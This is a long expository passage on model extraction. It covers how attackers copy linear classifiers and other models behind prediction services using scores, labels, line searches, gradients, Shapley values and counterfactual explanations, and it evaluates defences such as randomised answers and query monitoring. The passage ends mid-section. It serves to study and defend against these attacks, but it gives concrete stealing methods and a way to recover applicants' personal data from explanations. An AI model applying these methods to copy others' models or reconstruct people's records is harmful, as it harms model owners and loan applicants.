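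A theorem by Xian and colleagues would explain why the two figures converge. Suppose the service chooses each label by coin toss in a region that receives a share 2ε of all queries. Half of those labels are right, so users get a wrong label with probability ε. Suppose also that a second classifier of the same type as the owner's gives the opposite labels inside the region and the same labels outside it. Both classifiers fit the answers equally well, so the attacker has to guess between them. The copy is then either perfect or wrong on a share 2ε of inputs, so its average error rate is ε, the same as the users'.

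For a linear model with a noisy strip centred on its boundary, no such second classifier exists, because one hyperplane can't swap the labels on both sides of another. The attacker can fit the answers with any boundary that stays inside the strip. Even a boundary along the strip's edge mislabels only half the strip, and an attacker who knows the strip is centred can place the boundary in the middle. Given enough queries, the copy should therefore be more accurate than the answers honest users get.

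The newest defence tested on linear models randomises answers near the decision boundary and stores them for reuse. Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, consider a service that predicts costs with a linear model and returns the decision, such as which videos to recommend, with the lowest total cost. Returning the most likely class is a special case. If the predicted costs are close to a point where another decision would become the best, the service chooses at random between the best decision and its close alternatives. It makes this choice once for each set of alternatives, so repeating the query or querying a nearby input with the same alternatives gives the same decision.

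The expected loss to users is at most proportional to the width of the zone. In simulations with ten features, three attacks reached almost zero error within 3,000 queries without a defence. With a zone less than a tenth of a degree wide, measured as an angle between cost vectors, all three had larger errors at 3,000 queries, although the errors were still falling. For the same loss to users, the defence misled attackers more than adding fresh Gaussian noise to the predicted costs did. On real data from a video service, the attack that concentrated on boundaries was the more accurate when the defence was weak, but its error rose faster as the defence became stronger.

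These attackers treated every answer as the model's true output, and Elmachtoub and colleagues leave attackers who model the defence to future work, so it is hard to say how much protection the method offers. In a two-class model, storing one choice for the whole zone would give every input near the boundary the same label and so move the boundary to the edge of the zone. An attacker could then copy the moved boundary by line search. The copy would differ slightly from the owner's model but match the answers customers receive.

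### Answering from more than one model

A service can also randomise the model instead of the answers. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, analyse a filter that picks one of two classifiers at random for each input. Suppose the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the filter uses the first with probability q and the second otherwise. An attacker who fits a single classifier to the answers can do no better than copy the one used more often, which differs from the filter's answers at a rate of

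Δ × min(q, 1 − q).

If the classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of inputs and the filter uses each one half the time, the attacker's error is 5 per cent. The owner can raise this error only with classifiers that disagree more, but two accurate classifiers can't disagree much. If each is wrong on at most 3 per cent of inputs, they disagree on at most 6 per cent, and the attacker's error is at most 3 per cent.

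Vorobeychik and Li found that the owner should normally either use both classifiers equally or use only the better one. They had expected the best policy to favour the more accurate classifier gradually as its lead grew. Both the attacker's error and the owner's loss of accuracy grow in proportion to how often the worse classifier is used, up to one half, so if using it occasionally is worthwhile, using it half the time is better. In tests on spam filters, with naive Bayes models and support vector machines that each used half the features, randomising made copying less accurate. The benefit faded as the owner trained on more data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

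The analysis assumes an attacker who looks for one classifier. An attacker who repeats queries can learn more if both classifiers are linear and the filter chooses between them anew for every query. Repeating a query gives mixed answers where the classifiers disagree, and the edges of that region lie on the two decision boundaries.

Another version of this defence, by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang in 2014, draws new weights for every query from a distribution around a central set. Nearly all draws give the same label to inputs far from the boundary, so overall accuracy drops very little, but labels close to the boundary are almost random. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* found that its two query-efficient algorithms failed against this defence because most of their queries are close to the boundary. Majority voting didn't help either, since the wrong label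 was about as common near the boundary as the right one.

A much simpler attack succeeded for classifiers with no bias. The attacker picks random inputs of length 1, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the products. The parts of the inputs at right angles to w cancel out because they are equally likely to point either way. The parts along w add up because the label tends to have the same sign as w·x. The average therefore points in the direction of w, much as the Chow parameters do for yes/no features.

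This attack needs far more queries than a line search, because their number grows with the square of the precision. Recovering the weight vector to within an error of 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, and an error of 0.001 took about ten million. At Amazon's price, the rough copy would cost up to $1 and the precise one about $1,000. This defence was the only one in the study that made a precise copy expensive. However, the attacker can send all the queries at once, so the attack need not take long.

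### Errors chosen to mislead

Random errors cancel out, but a service could choose its errors to mislead an attacker. Learning theorists study this as adversarial label noise, where the errors may follow any pattern. The learner has to find a halfspace that agrees with the labels almost as often as the best one. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves that this can be infeasible even for classifiers with no bias and normally distributed inputs, assuming that Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, takes nearly exponential time to solve. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an error rate within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + κ) of the best halfspace's, for any κ > 0.

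A useful service would be hard to build on this result. Huang and Juba prove it by turning cryptographic problems into sets of labels that are either completely random or agree with some hidden halfspace more often than chance, but a customer wants answers that are nearly always right. If a service gives wrong labels to 1 per cent of inputs, known methods can efficiently find a halfspace that disagrees with its answers on at most a constant multiple of 1 per cent of inputs, whatever the pattern of errors. The theorem also assumes that the learner receives random examples, whereas an attacker can choose inputs.

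### Why private training doesn't hide the weights

Differential privacy is a standard way to protect the people in a training set. It adds randomness to training so that including or leaving out any one person's record hardly changes the probability of any resulting model. An outsider who studies the model can then learn little about that person.

This guarantee applies to the records, not the weights. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight and the bias to zero. The method is perfectly private because the records do not affect the model. An attacker who queries the model always gets a probability of 0.5, computes log-odds of zero and correctly concludes that all the weights are zero. A more useful private method would produce other weights, and the attacker would recover them with the same equations.

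Tests in *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), which studies attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, support the argument. In those tests, differentially private training didn't prevent extraction and had no significant effect on the decision boundaries. Private training may still be worthwhile if the owner is concerned that a copy could reveal information about the people in the training data.

To hide the weights, the owner would have to apply differential privacy to them directly, so that slightly different weights give answers that are hard to tell apart. Tramèr and colleagues left open how to do this and how much noise it would take. Zheng and colleagues applied the idea to labels near the boundary. Every answer reveals a little more, and the privacy budget is the total that all answers may reveal. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional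 Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) criticises Zheng and colleagues for not working out how to set this budget, and proposes Gaussian noise with a budget that changes over time.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

The remaining option is to leave the answers unchanged and limit how many each customer gets. If the service returns precise scores, the limit has to be very low to work. In the 2016 tests, a customer could have copied the average two-class model with 41 predictions. Anyone who has bought a few hundred predictions for ordinary use and kept the scores probably already has enough equations to copy the model, provided they know the features.

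Raising prices has the same problem. To earn $10,000 from a customer before they can copy a 41-parameter model, the owner would have to charge about $244 per prediction. Several customers could also each buy a few predictions and combine the equations.

Detection systems look for unusual patterns of queries. Xian and colleagues describe one that checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow the bell curve typical of honest use. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* discusses two others. One, by Kesarwani and colleagues, uses a decision tree as a stand-in for the model and continually estimates how much of the model a customer's queries have revealed. It can fail if the model is too complex for a tree to approximate, and it assumes that honest inputs look like the training data. The other checks for queries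 close to the decision boundary, but Juuti and colleagues found that it was ineffective, raised many false alarms and didn't work for inputs with many features.

An attacker who solves equations need not produce any of these patterns, because realistic inputs also work, such as the ordinary sentences that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used. Detection is more likely to succeed when the service returns only labels, because a line search sends many inputs that differ in a single feature and move steadily closer to the boundary, and the whole attack takes hundreds or thousands of queries. An attacker could avoid this pattern by training a copy on realistic inputs, but would need more queries.

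A service can also slow queries down instead of refusing them. *Let Them Steal* (2026) mentions proof-of-work schemes, which make the customer's computer do extra calculation for each query but leave the answers unchanged. This could hold up an attacker who needs ten million queries. But recovering an average two-class model takes only 41 queries, or 41 minutes if each query required a minute of computing.

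## How many yes/no answers are needed, and why linearity keeps the number small

In the 2016 tests, copying an average two-class model took 41 probability scores or about 2,050 labels. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a label provides much less information than a score. A counting argument gives a minimum number of labels that any attacker needs, and several algorithms come close to it.

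### The smallest number that could work

The labels of a classifier with two features and no bias depend only on the direction of its weight vector, which is a point on a circle with circumference 2π. An attacker who wants this direction to within ε needs enough possible estimates to cover the circle. Each estimate is within ε of the directions in an arc of length 2ε, so the attacker needs at least π/ε of them, or 31,416 for ε = 0.0001.

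After q labels, the attacker has seen one of at most 2^q sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one estimate. Fourteen labels allow 16,384 estimates, which is too few, and 15 allow 32,768, so an attacker needs at least 15 labels to guarantee this precision. This limit holds even if each query depends on earlier answers, because the count includes every possible sequence of answers. Guessing doesn't help much, since an attacker with ten labels has at most a 3 per cent chance of a good enough estimate if the direction is random.

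Each further free number in the model multiplies the count of distinguishable weight vectors by roughly 1/ε. A classifier with d features and a bias has d free numbers, since labels don't determine the scale, so the attacker needs about

d × log₂(1/ε)

labels. Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf (2026), in *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions*, explain the bound in these terms and trace it to work from 1993. The average two-class model in the 2016 tests had 40 features. For ε = 0.0001, each free number takes 13.3 bits, and the model takes about 532 labels.

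A label provides a full bit only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the attacker is already 99 per cent sure of the answer, the label provides 0.08 bits on average. Random inputs are therefore a poor choice, because even a rough copy predicts most of their labels. According to Krivcenko and colleagues, learning from random examples takes on the order of d/ε labels, or 400,000 for the 40-feature model. If a service flips one label in ten at random, each label provides at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum number of labels rises to about 1,000.

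A score provides far more information than a yes/no answer. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that Amazon returned scores with 16 significant digits, or about 53 bits, and BigML returned scores with five decimal places, or about 17 bits. Scores also determine the scale of the weights, so the attacker has to find 41 numbers, or about 545 bits at the same precision. Forty-one scores from BigML could hold 680 bits, and 41 from Amazon more than 2,000. If scores were rounded to two decimal places, each would hold at most 6.7 bits, and the attacker would need at least 82 scores.

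An attacker needs 41 of Amazon's scores to find 41 unknowns, because each score gives only one equation, even though 11 scores would contain enough bits. An attacker who sees only labels is limited by the number of bits instead, and so needs roughly log₂(1/ε) times as many queries. That factor is 13 for a precision of 0.0001 and 30 for a precision of one in a billion. At a precision of 0.0001, an owner who withholds scores can be sure of only a 13-fold increase in queries. The measured increase was 50-fold, so a better method could have saved the attacker up to three quarters of the labels.

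### Halving what remains

An attacker reaches the bound if every query rules out half of the remaining weight vectors. This is simple with two features, because the remaining directions form an arc and the attacker can pick the query that splits it in half. Reaching a precision of 0.0001 then takes 15 queries, the minimum the bound allows.

With 40 features, the remaining weight vectors form a many-sided region on a high-dimensional sphere, and finding a query that halves it is often too slow to be practical. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2015) replaces the region with the largest ellipsoid consistent with all the answers so far. The ellipsoid's centre is the current estimate of the weights, and any query at right angles to this estimate cuts the ellipsoid in half.

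The method always cuts the ellipsoid across its longest available axis. Badly placed cuts, even if each one halves the volume, can flatten the ellipsoid until it has almost no volume but is still long in one direction. The attacker is then as unsure as before about the weight vector's component in that direction.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method on random classifiers with 25, 50 and 75 features. With d features, the error after m queries was about e^(−m/(2d)). At that rate, a precision of 0.0001 takes about 460 queries with 25 features. This was less than 3 per cent of the number needed by uncertainty sampling, a standard method that queries random inputs on the boundary of the current estimate. The rate comes from experiments, not a proof. The method also depends on correct labels, because after one wrong answer the ellipsoid can shrink around a region that doesn't contain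 the true weights.

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) extends the two-dimensional search to any number of dimensions. The attacker picks two features and sets all the others to zero, so the labels depend on just two weights, and bisecting the circle gives the ratio between them. The attacker then replaces the two features with a single new one, the direction just found, and pairs it with another of the original features. After d − 1 searches, the remaining direction is the estimate of the whole weight vector.

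The errors of the separate searches add up. Chen and colleagues prove that the total is at most 5(d − 1) times the error of one search, so each search has to be more precise than the final answer. This puts d inside the logarithm, so their proof supports a query count closer to d × log(d/ε) than to the d × log(1/ε) they state, though the difference is small for moderate d.

To cope with wrong labels, the search keeps a probability for every direction on the circle. If the service flips one label in ten, the search multiplies the probability of the directions that agree with each answer by 1.8 and the probability of the others by 0.2. It then chooses the next query to split the total probability evenly. In tests with 1,000 features and the same number of queries, its errors were ten to a thousand times smaller than those from repeating each query and taking the majority answer.

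These methods are for classifiers without a bias, but a bias is the same as a weight on an additional feature that always equals 1. To find the label x would get if this feature had some other nonzero value z, the attacker queries x/z and reverses the answer if z is negative. The 40-feature model with a bias can therefore be treated as a 41-feature model without one. The numbers for ε = 0.0001 are as follows.

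| What the attacker uses | Queries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Precise scores | 41 | exact minimum |
| Labels, any method | at least 532 | counting bound |
| Labels, ellipsoid method | about 755 | rate measured in experiments |
| Labels, two-dimensional searches | 920 | proved guarantee |
| Labels of random inputs | on the order of 400,000 | proved up to a constant factor |

Lowd and Meek's line searches also compare well. They would take about 850 queries, counted as in the three-feature example, if the 40 weights were similar in size. The later methods improve on them more in reliability than in speed, because they need no assumption about the smallest weight and the two-dimensional searches tolerate noise.

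### Labelling a whole data set

A copy with almost the right direction can still mislabel many inputs. If most of a lender's applicants have totals very close to zero, a copy whose weights are off by 0.0001 may get many of them wrong. *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) solves a version of the problem that avoids this, in which the learner must find the labels of all N given inputs but may also query any others.

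A hyperplane can divide N points in d dimensions in roughly N^d ways, so the learner needs about d × log₂N labels. For 10,000 applicants and 40 features, that is again 532. Computational geometers had worked on the problem for 35 years under the name "point location". A general method from 1993 needed on the order of d⁵ × log N queries, and later ones brought the power of d down to three and then two. The method of Hopkins and colleagues needs on the order of

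d × log²d × log(N/δ)

queries, where δ is the permitted chance of any mistake.

The learner starts much as Lowd and Meek did, by picking a reference input and measuring the contribution of each of d perpendicular directions relative to the reference total. It can then add up these contributions to estimate the total for any input, and so its label, without a query. The estimate is too rough for inputs whose totals are close to zero, so the learner stretches the coordinates to spread the unlabelled inputs more evenly in all directions. This changes no labels as long as the weights change to match.

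In the new coordinates, many small totals or many directions to measure could still slow the learner down. The central step of the proof is to show that the two don't occur together. For some number k, a share k/d of the inputs have large enough totals when the learner looks only at about k directions, so the learner can label that share with roughly k queries. A smaller k means each round labels fewer inputs but also uses fewer queries, so labelling a fixed share of the inputs takes about d queries whatever k is, ignoring logarithmic factors. Repeating this shrinks the unlabelled set geometrically.

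To copy a model, an attacker can replace the customer list with N realistic inputs, where N is about d/ε, or slightly more with logarithmic factors, and label them all using this method. These are the 400,000 random examples from the table, but the attacker infers nearly all of their labels instead of querying the model for them. With high probability, any linear classifier that fits the labels misclassifies at most a fraction ε of realistic inputs. This guarantee holds for any distribution of realistic inputs. Hopkins and colleagues note that earlier practical methods seemed to do as well in experiments but had no such proof.

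The result describes growth rates, though, and has little practical use for a model with 40 features. With base-2 logarithms, log²d is already about 28, not counting any hidden constant factor.

### What free choice of inputs is worth

All of these methods require the attacker to make up inputs. A pool-based learner can only request labels for inputs in a large, unlabelled collection, and this restriction can remove nearly all the advantage of choosing queries.

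Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, show that even a linear classifier can take many queries to learn if the learner can query only a fixed set of points. Suppose a rule labels exactly one of 10,000 points "yes". Each "no" rules out only one point, so the learner may have to query almost all of them. If the points lie on a convex curve in the plane, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so each of these rules is a linear classifier with two features. A learner restricted to those points may still have to query almost all of them. In general, such a learner needs about 1/ε labels, while one that can query any point needs on the order of log(1/ε).

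The learner needs fewer queries if it can query points away from the curve. Suppose the points lie on a circle of radius 1. The line cuts off only a tiny sliver, but the "yes" region continues beyond the circle and widens. At 100 times the radius, it covers almost half of all directions. If the learner queries four points at that distance, at right angles to each other, at least one must get a "yes". The centre gets a "no", and line searches between the two labels locate the boundary in a few dozen queries.

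Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, credit the circle argument to Dasgupta (2004) and note that it works for any set of distinct points on a circle. They show that if the weight vector must point in one of D known directions, a pool-based learner needs on the order of D + log N labels for N points, and that this many is also sufficient. For example, if the classifier compares a single feature with a threshold, D is the number of features. With 40 features and 10,000 inputs, D + log₂N is about 53, while a separate binary search for each feature would take more than 500 queries. Their method saves queries by choosing inputs that advance many of the searches at once.

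A pool can also stand in for free queries if it is large and varied enough. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, works out when. For a classifier with no bias, only the direction of an input from the origin matters. A learner who wants the label of a made-up input can use a pool input in nearly the same direction, or one in nearly the opposite direction with its label reversed. This works if the data meet two conditions:

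- No hyperplane through the origin contains a positive share of the data.
- Every range of directions, taken together with its opposite, contains a positive share of the data.

Under these conditions, on the order of d × log³d × log(d/(εδ)) labels are enough, a factor of log d more than with free queries. If either condition fails, a pool-based learner can need about 1/ε labels even with an unlimited pool, while a learner with free queries still needs only about log(1/ε).

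Sharma's method saves labels but needs a pool of unlabelled data that grows exponentially with the number of features, even when all directions are equally common. With 40 features, a learner would have to collect about 10⁴⁰ random inputs before expecting one within six degrees of a given direction or its opposite. No pool size chosen in advance is always enough. For any such size, and for three or more features, Sharma constructs data that satisfy both conditions but still require about 1/ε labels.

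Everyday data often fail the conditions. Word counts are never negative, so a direction that combines positive and negative values has no inputs near it or near its opposite. If a word is missing from most emails, most of the data lie on the hyperplane where its count is zero. The guarantee doesn't cover such data sets, though some may still need few labels. Someone who can submit only genuine emails or loan applications will therefore probably need many more labels than an attacker who can send arbitrary numbers.

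Free queries long had a poor reputation for a different reason. Baum and Lang reported in 1992 that learning from made-up queries can work poorly when a person answers them. Black and colleagues explain that synthetic data may not have a sensible label. For example, a person may be unable to label a blend of two handwritten digits.

A deployed model can label any list of numbers, even one that no email or borrower could produce, because w·x + b is always defined and its sign determines the label. A loan applicant with a negative age gets a decision unless the service checks for impossible values first. If it does, the attacker can still search within the permitted region, as with any other limit on the features.

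### Few unknowns

The counting bound applies to any model, so it can't by itself explain why linear models take so few queries to copy. Part of the explanation is their size, because the number of queries grows with the number of parameters even when all other conditions favour the attacker. Copying a spam filter with 290,000 features, the size of Lowd and Meek's, would take 290,001 precise scores.

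Polynomial kernels show the effect of size alone. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel model uses it to compare a new input with stored training examples. With the kernel (x·x′ + 1)², multiplying out these comparisons gives a weighted sum of the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The model is linear in this longer list, although it is curved in the original features. An attacker who knows the kernel can compute the list for any input.

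With 40 features, a model with a quadratic kernel has 861 weights, including the bias. If the model is a logistic regression that returns precise probabilities, 861 suitable inputs determine all the weights, and the equations are as easy to solve as before. Line searches were difficult because the attacker couldn't set a feature and its square separately, but here ordinary inputs supply enough different equations. A cubic kernel would raise the number of weights to 12,341, and the attacker would still need only one score per weight.

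### One change of label along any line

A model with few parameters can still be hard to copy from labels. An interval on a line has only two parameters, its end points, yet Wang and Dughmi show that learning one takes on the order of 1/ε labels, even when the learner can choose which points to query. An interval of width 0.0001 could be in any of 10,000 places between 0 and 1, and a "no" at one place leaves nearly all the others possible.

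A linear classifier changes its label at most once along any straight line, so a line search can discard half of the remaining range after each answer. A classifier that answers "yes" only inside an interval changes its label twice, so two "no" answers may or may not have a "yes" between them, and the learner can't tell which half to search.

Finding the first "yes" is the hard part of locating an interval. An attacker who already has an input inside the interval can run one line search to the left and another to the right, and locate both ends to within 0.0001 in about 27 queries. Lowd and Meek assumed that their spammer starts with one input of each label. This assumption removes the hard part for an interval, but it matters little for a linear classifier with unlimited real-valued features, because two queries far enough out in opposite directions will almost always get different labels.

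An interval is also the simplest combination of linear classifiers. It returns "yes" when x passes two threshold rules, x is at least a and x is at most b. Joining just two linear rules with "and" can therefore raise the number of queries needed from logarithmic to proportional to 1/ε. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Stevens and Lowd on how hard it is to evade such combinations.

Not every combination is hard. Black and colleagues study a rule that outputs "yes" when x₁ is at least i and x₂ is at least −i, for an unknown whole number i. They show that a learner confined to points of the form (j, −j) must query all of them. A learner that can query any point can set x₁ to a very large value, which satisfies the first condition, and then find the threshold for x₂ by line search. Softmax models with a single feature are also easier than intervals. A class may be predicted only in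 a narrow range, but the model predicts different classes on either side of that range, so a line search between the two sides leads to it.

Checking a copy of a model can take far fewer queries than making one, even when the model is almost linear. Wang and Dughmi construct a family of classifiers based on continuous functions with exactly four linear pieces. If the learner has already guessed which of these classifiers a service uses, two well-chosen queries are enough to confirm it. Without a correct guess to start from, any method needs a number of queries that grows as a power of 1/ε.

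### The same slope everywhere

A linear boundary has the same slope at every point, so measurements in one small region determine the model everywhere. Krivcenko and colleagues describe this with a height function, which gives the distance from an input to the boundary along a fixed direction. Moving any input by one unit along feature i changes its height by the same amount, which is proportional to w_i.

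An attack designed for quantum computers can measure the slope in all directions at once. This reduces the number of queries to the order of log(d/ε), fewer than would be possible if each label gave at most one bit. The owner would have to run the model on a quantum computer and let the attacker query it on many inputs in superposition.

Decision trees aren't linear, and copying one can take many more queries. A tree uses a series of tests to sort inputs into separate regions, called leaves, each with its own answer. Learning about one leaf doesn't reveal the answer in another. Tramèr and colleagues copied a tree for German credit decisions, with 11 features and 26 leaves, that they had put up for sale on BigML. They needed 1,150 queries when they used scores to recognise each leaf and queries with missing values to explore the tree from the top. Without missing values, they needed 1,722.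 A logistic regression on 11 numeric features would have taken 12 queries.

The radial kernel, e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²), also makes a model local, because the influence of each stored example fades quickly with distance, at a rate set by γ. Unlike a polynomial kernel, it corresponds to an infinite list of features, so the attacker can't write down a finite set of weights and solve for them. For support vector machines with this kernel, which return only labels, Tramèr and colleagues had to train copies on the answers. With 2,050 queries on average, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99 per cent of inputs. That may be enough for an attacker, but the attacker can no longer guarantee arbitrary precision by doing a few more halvings.

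They also attacked logistic regressions with a radial kernel, which return probabilities. The unknowns in these models include the stored training examples. One model recognised handwritten digits by comparing them with 20 stored images, and had 1,490 unknowns. From 5,000 queries, each returning ten probabilities, the attack recovered images that visibly resembled the stored ones. A second model stored all 1,257 training images, and they fitted a copy that stored only ten. The ten recovered images looked like averages of the digits in each class. An owner who chose this kind of model to make copying harder would expose individual training records in a way that a linear model does not.

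### Nothing hidden between the input and the sum

In a linear model, each unknown weight multiplies a number that the attacker chose or can compute. A neural network with one hidden layer first uses unknown weights to turn the input into intermediate values, then applies a softmax regression to them. The attacker does not see these intermediate values.

Tramèr and colleagues trained such a network on the census data they had used for the softmax model of race. With 105 features, 20 hidden units and five classes, the network had 2,225 unknowns. This was about four times as many as the softmax model, which took 530 queries to copy perfectly.

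| Queries to the network | Same label on test data | Same label on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The attack in the last row used 21 times as many queries as the softmax attack and was still not perfect. The number of unknowns accounts for only a fourfold increase. The attackers also had enough equations, since each answer contained four independent probabilities, so 2,225 queries gave 8,900 values for 2,225 unknowns.

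The equations were hard to solve because the search for the network's weights, unlike the search for a softmax model's, can stop at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights improves the fit but the copy still differs from the original. More queries reduced this problem in practice but did not eliminate it. Across all the multiclass data sets, copying a network with 20 hidden units took 5,410 queries on average for more than 99.9 per cent agreement, and 54,100 for agreement on every tested input.

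The networks were even harder to copy when they returned labels without scores. Copies made from an average of 108,200 labels agreed with the originals on 99.16 per cent of test inputs and 98.24 per cent of random ones. Choosing queries near the boundary had helped a great deal with linear models, but with networks it worked little better than choosing them at random.

If the attackers had known the hidden layer, they could have computed its 20 values for any input. The rest of the network is a softmax regression on those values, so they could have copied it with 21 precise answers.

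## Explanations that reveal the whole model

Measuring a linear model's slope from labels or scores takes at least one query per feature. A service that explains its decisions may reveal the whole slope in a single answer.

### Why services give reasons

Developers use explanations to debug models, auditors use them to look for bias, and customers use them to find out how to get a different decision. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) gives the example of a bank that refuses a mortgage and advises the applicant to raise their salary by 500 and their credit score by 100. The advice is a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to an input that would have changed the model's decision.

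Lenders also have legal reasons to explain their decisions. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as requiring an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects someone. Otto and colleagues explain banks' preference for simple models by citing the same regulation, along with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk.

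Counterfactual explanations can endanger the secrecy of a linear model, because every decision it makes depends on the features in the same way. Wang and colleagues recount that some researchers had thought these explanations would not endanger a model's secrecy, because each one describes only a few dependencies for a single input.

### Gradients

A gradient lists how fast a model's output changes as each feature increases. For images, services can display it as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced a prediction most. The total w·x + b changes at the rate w_i as feature i increases, whatever the input, so its gradient is w. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that one gradient query therefore reveals every weight. The gradient doesn't include the bias b, but subtracting w·x from the total for any one input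 gives it.

If the service returns the gradient of the probability instead, the answer is

p(1 − p) × w.

The attacker then also needs the probability p, to divide the gradient by p(1 − p). Without it, the gradient reveals only the ratios between the weights. For the input (1, 0, 2), the example model with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −1 gives a probability of 0.881, so p(1 − p) is 0.105. The gradient is (0.2100, −0.1050, 0.0525), and dividing it by 0.105 gives the model's weights. The log-odds are 2 and w·x is 3, so the bias is −1.

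The same approach works for softmax models. The gradients of ln p_i and ln p_j differ by w_i − w_j, so a gradient and a probability for every class at one input determine the model's parameters up to a shift common to all classes, which does not affect the probabilities.

Milli and colleagues tested gradient queries on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For a one-layer model, one gradient query produced a copy as accurate as the original. They calculate that ordinary queries would take 784, one per pixel, because their formula has no bias term. The advantage shrank for more complex models. Gradients reduced the number of queries about 100-fold for small networks on the same images, and about tenfold for two large networks on a harder set of photographs. In a network with one layer of ReLU units, the gradient is constant only within each linear piece, so the attacker must search for where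 it changes.

Many services would process the gradient before displaying it. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients at slightly altered copies of the input to produce a cleaner picture. Milli and colleagues found that this made practically no difference to their attack. In a two-class linear model, all the averaged gradients point in the same direction, so their average still reveals the ratios between the weights. Rounding removes more information when the model is very confident. With a total of 10, the example model's probability gradient rounds to (0.0001, 0, 0) at four decimals, but the attacker can query closer to the boundary, where the gradient is larger.

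Shapley values are another common explanation. They divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. If m_i is the average value of feature i and the explanation treats the features as independent, a linear total assigns feature i the value

w_i(x_i − m_i).

An attacker who gets exact Shapley values for two inputs that differ in every feature can recover all the weights by subtracting one list of values from the other and dividing each result by the difference in that feature. Someone who knows the weights and averages can also solve the formula for x_i and so recover an applicant's data from a leaked report, except for features with zero weight. This works even if the applicant's record was not in the training data. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks through explanations, describes a proof by Toma and Kikuchi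 that exact Shapley values allow this kind of reconstruction for linear regression.

### The shortest way to the boundary

Otto and colleagues prove that one exact counterfactual can reveal the entire decision boundary of a linear classifier. If the service measures changes by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the counterfactual lies on the shortest path from the input to the boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The weight vector w is also perpendicular to the boundary, because moving along the boundary leaves w·x unchanged. The change from the input to its counterfactual therefore points along w or directly against it.

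For the example model, the total at the origin is −1. Moving from the origin by s times w adds s × (2² + 1² + 0.5²) = 5.25s to the total, so the path reaches the boundary at s = 1/5.25. The counterfactual is (0.381, −0.190, 0.095), which is proportional to w. The attacker uses its coordinates as weights and chooses the bias, −0.190, that puts the counterfactual on the boundary. Rescaling the first weight to 1 gives weights (1, −0.5, 0.25) and bias −0.5, the same copy that Lowd and Meek's method needed 38 label queries to find.

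The attacker still needs one label to know which side of the boundary is "yes". One probability gives the scale of the owner's weights and bias, which the counterfactual doesn't reveal. The origin scores 0.269, which corresponds to a total of −1, so the attacker multiplies the recovered weights and bias by 5.25.

The theorem also covers other distances that are differentiable everywhere except at zero. The gradient of the distance function at the change is then proportional to w, though the change itself may not be. For instance, a service might halve every change in x₂ before calculating the Euclidean distance. The counterfactual would then change the features in the proportions 2, −4 and 0.5. An attacker who knows the distance can correct for this, but one who assumes ordinary Euclidean distance would get −4 for the second weight instead of −1.

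### Distances with corners

Two common distances, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, aren't differentiable everywhere. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all features, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute change in any one feature. With three features, the points within a fixed ℓ1 distance of an input form an octahedron, and those within a fixed ℓ∞ distance form a cube. A plane can touch a corner of either shape at many angles, so the point of contact doesn't determine the weights.

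Under ℓ1, the smallest change alters only the feature with the largest weight in absolute value, as it did for Lowd and Meek's spammer. From the origin, the counterfactual is (0.5, 0, 0), so the attacker learns that no other weight is larger in absolute value than the first. Under ℓ∞, the counterfactual is (0.286, −0.286, 0.286), which reveals the sign of every weight but not its size.

Each of these counterfactuals still lies on the boundary, so it gives an equation. Three ℓ1 counterfactuals are enough to recover the example model if the attacker sets w₁ = 1.

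| Input | Counterfactual | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 + b = 0 | b = −0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 + w₂ + b = 0 | w₂ = −0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.25, 0, 1) | 0.25 + w₃ + b = 0 | w₃ = 0.25 |

Otto and colleagues prove that d + 1 counterfactuals are enough for any such distance, provided the first input isn't on the boundary. The attacker uses the first counterfactual to find the direction in which the service moves inputs, then picks d more inputs whose counterfactuals will give independent equations. In practice, d random inputs would almost always give independent equations too.

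Otto and colleagues recommend non-differentiable distances to owners who want more privacy, but the gain is limited. To recover a model with 40 features, an attacker would need 41 explanations instead of one, which is also the number of probability scores they would need. Each ℓ1 counterfactual also saves the attacker a line search, because the service has already located the boundary.

### Counterfactuals with a margin

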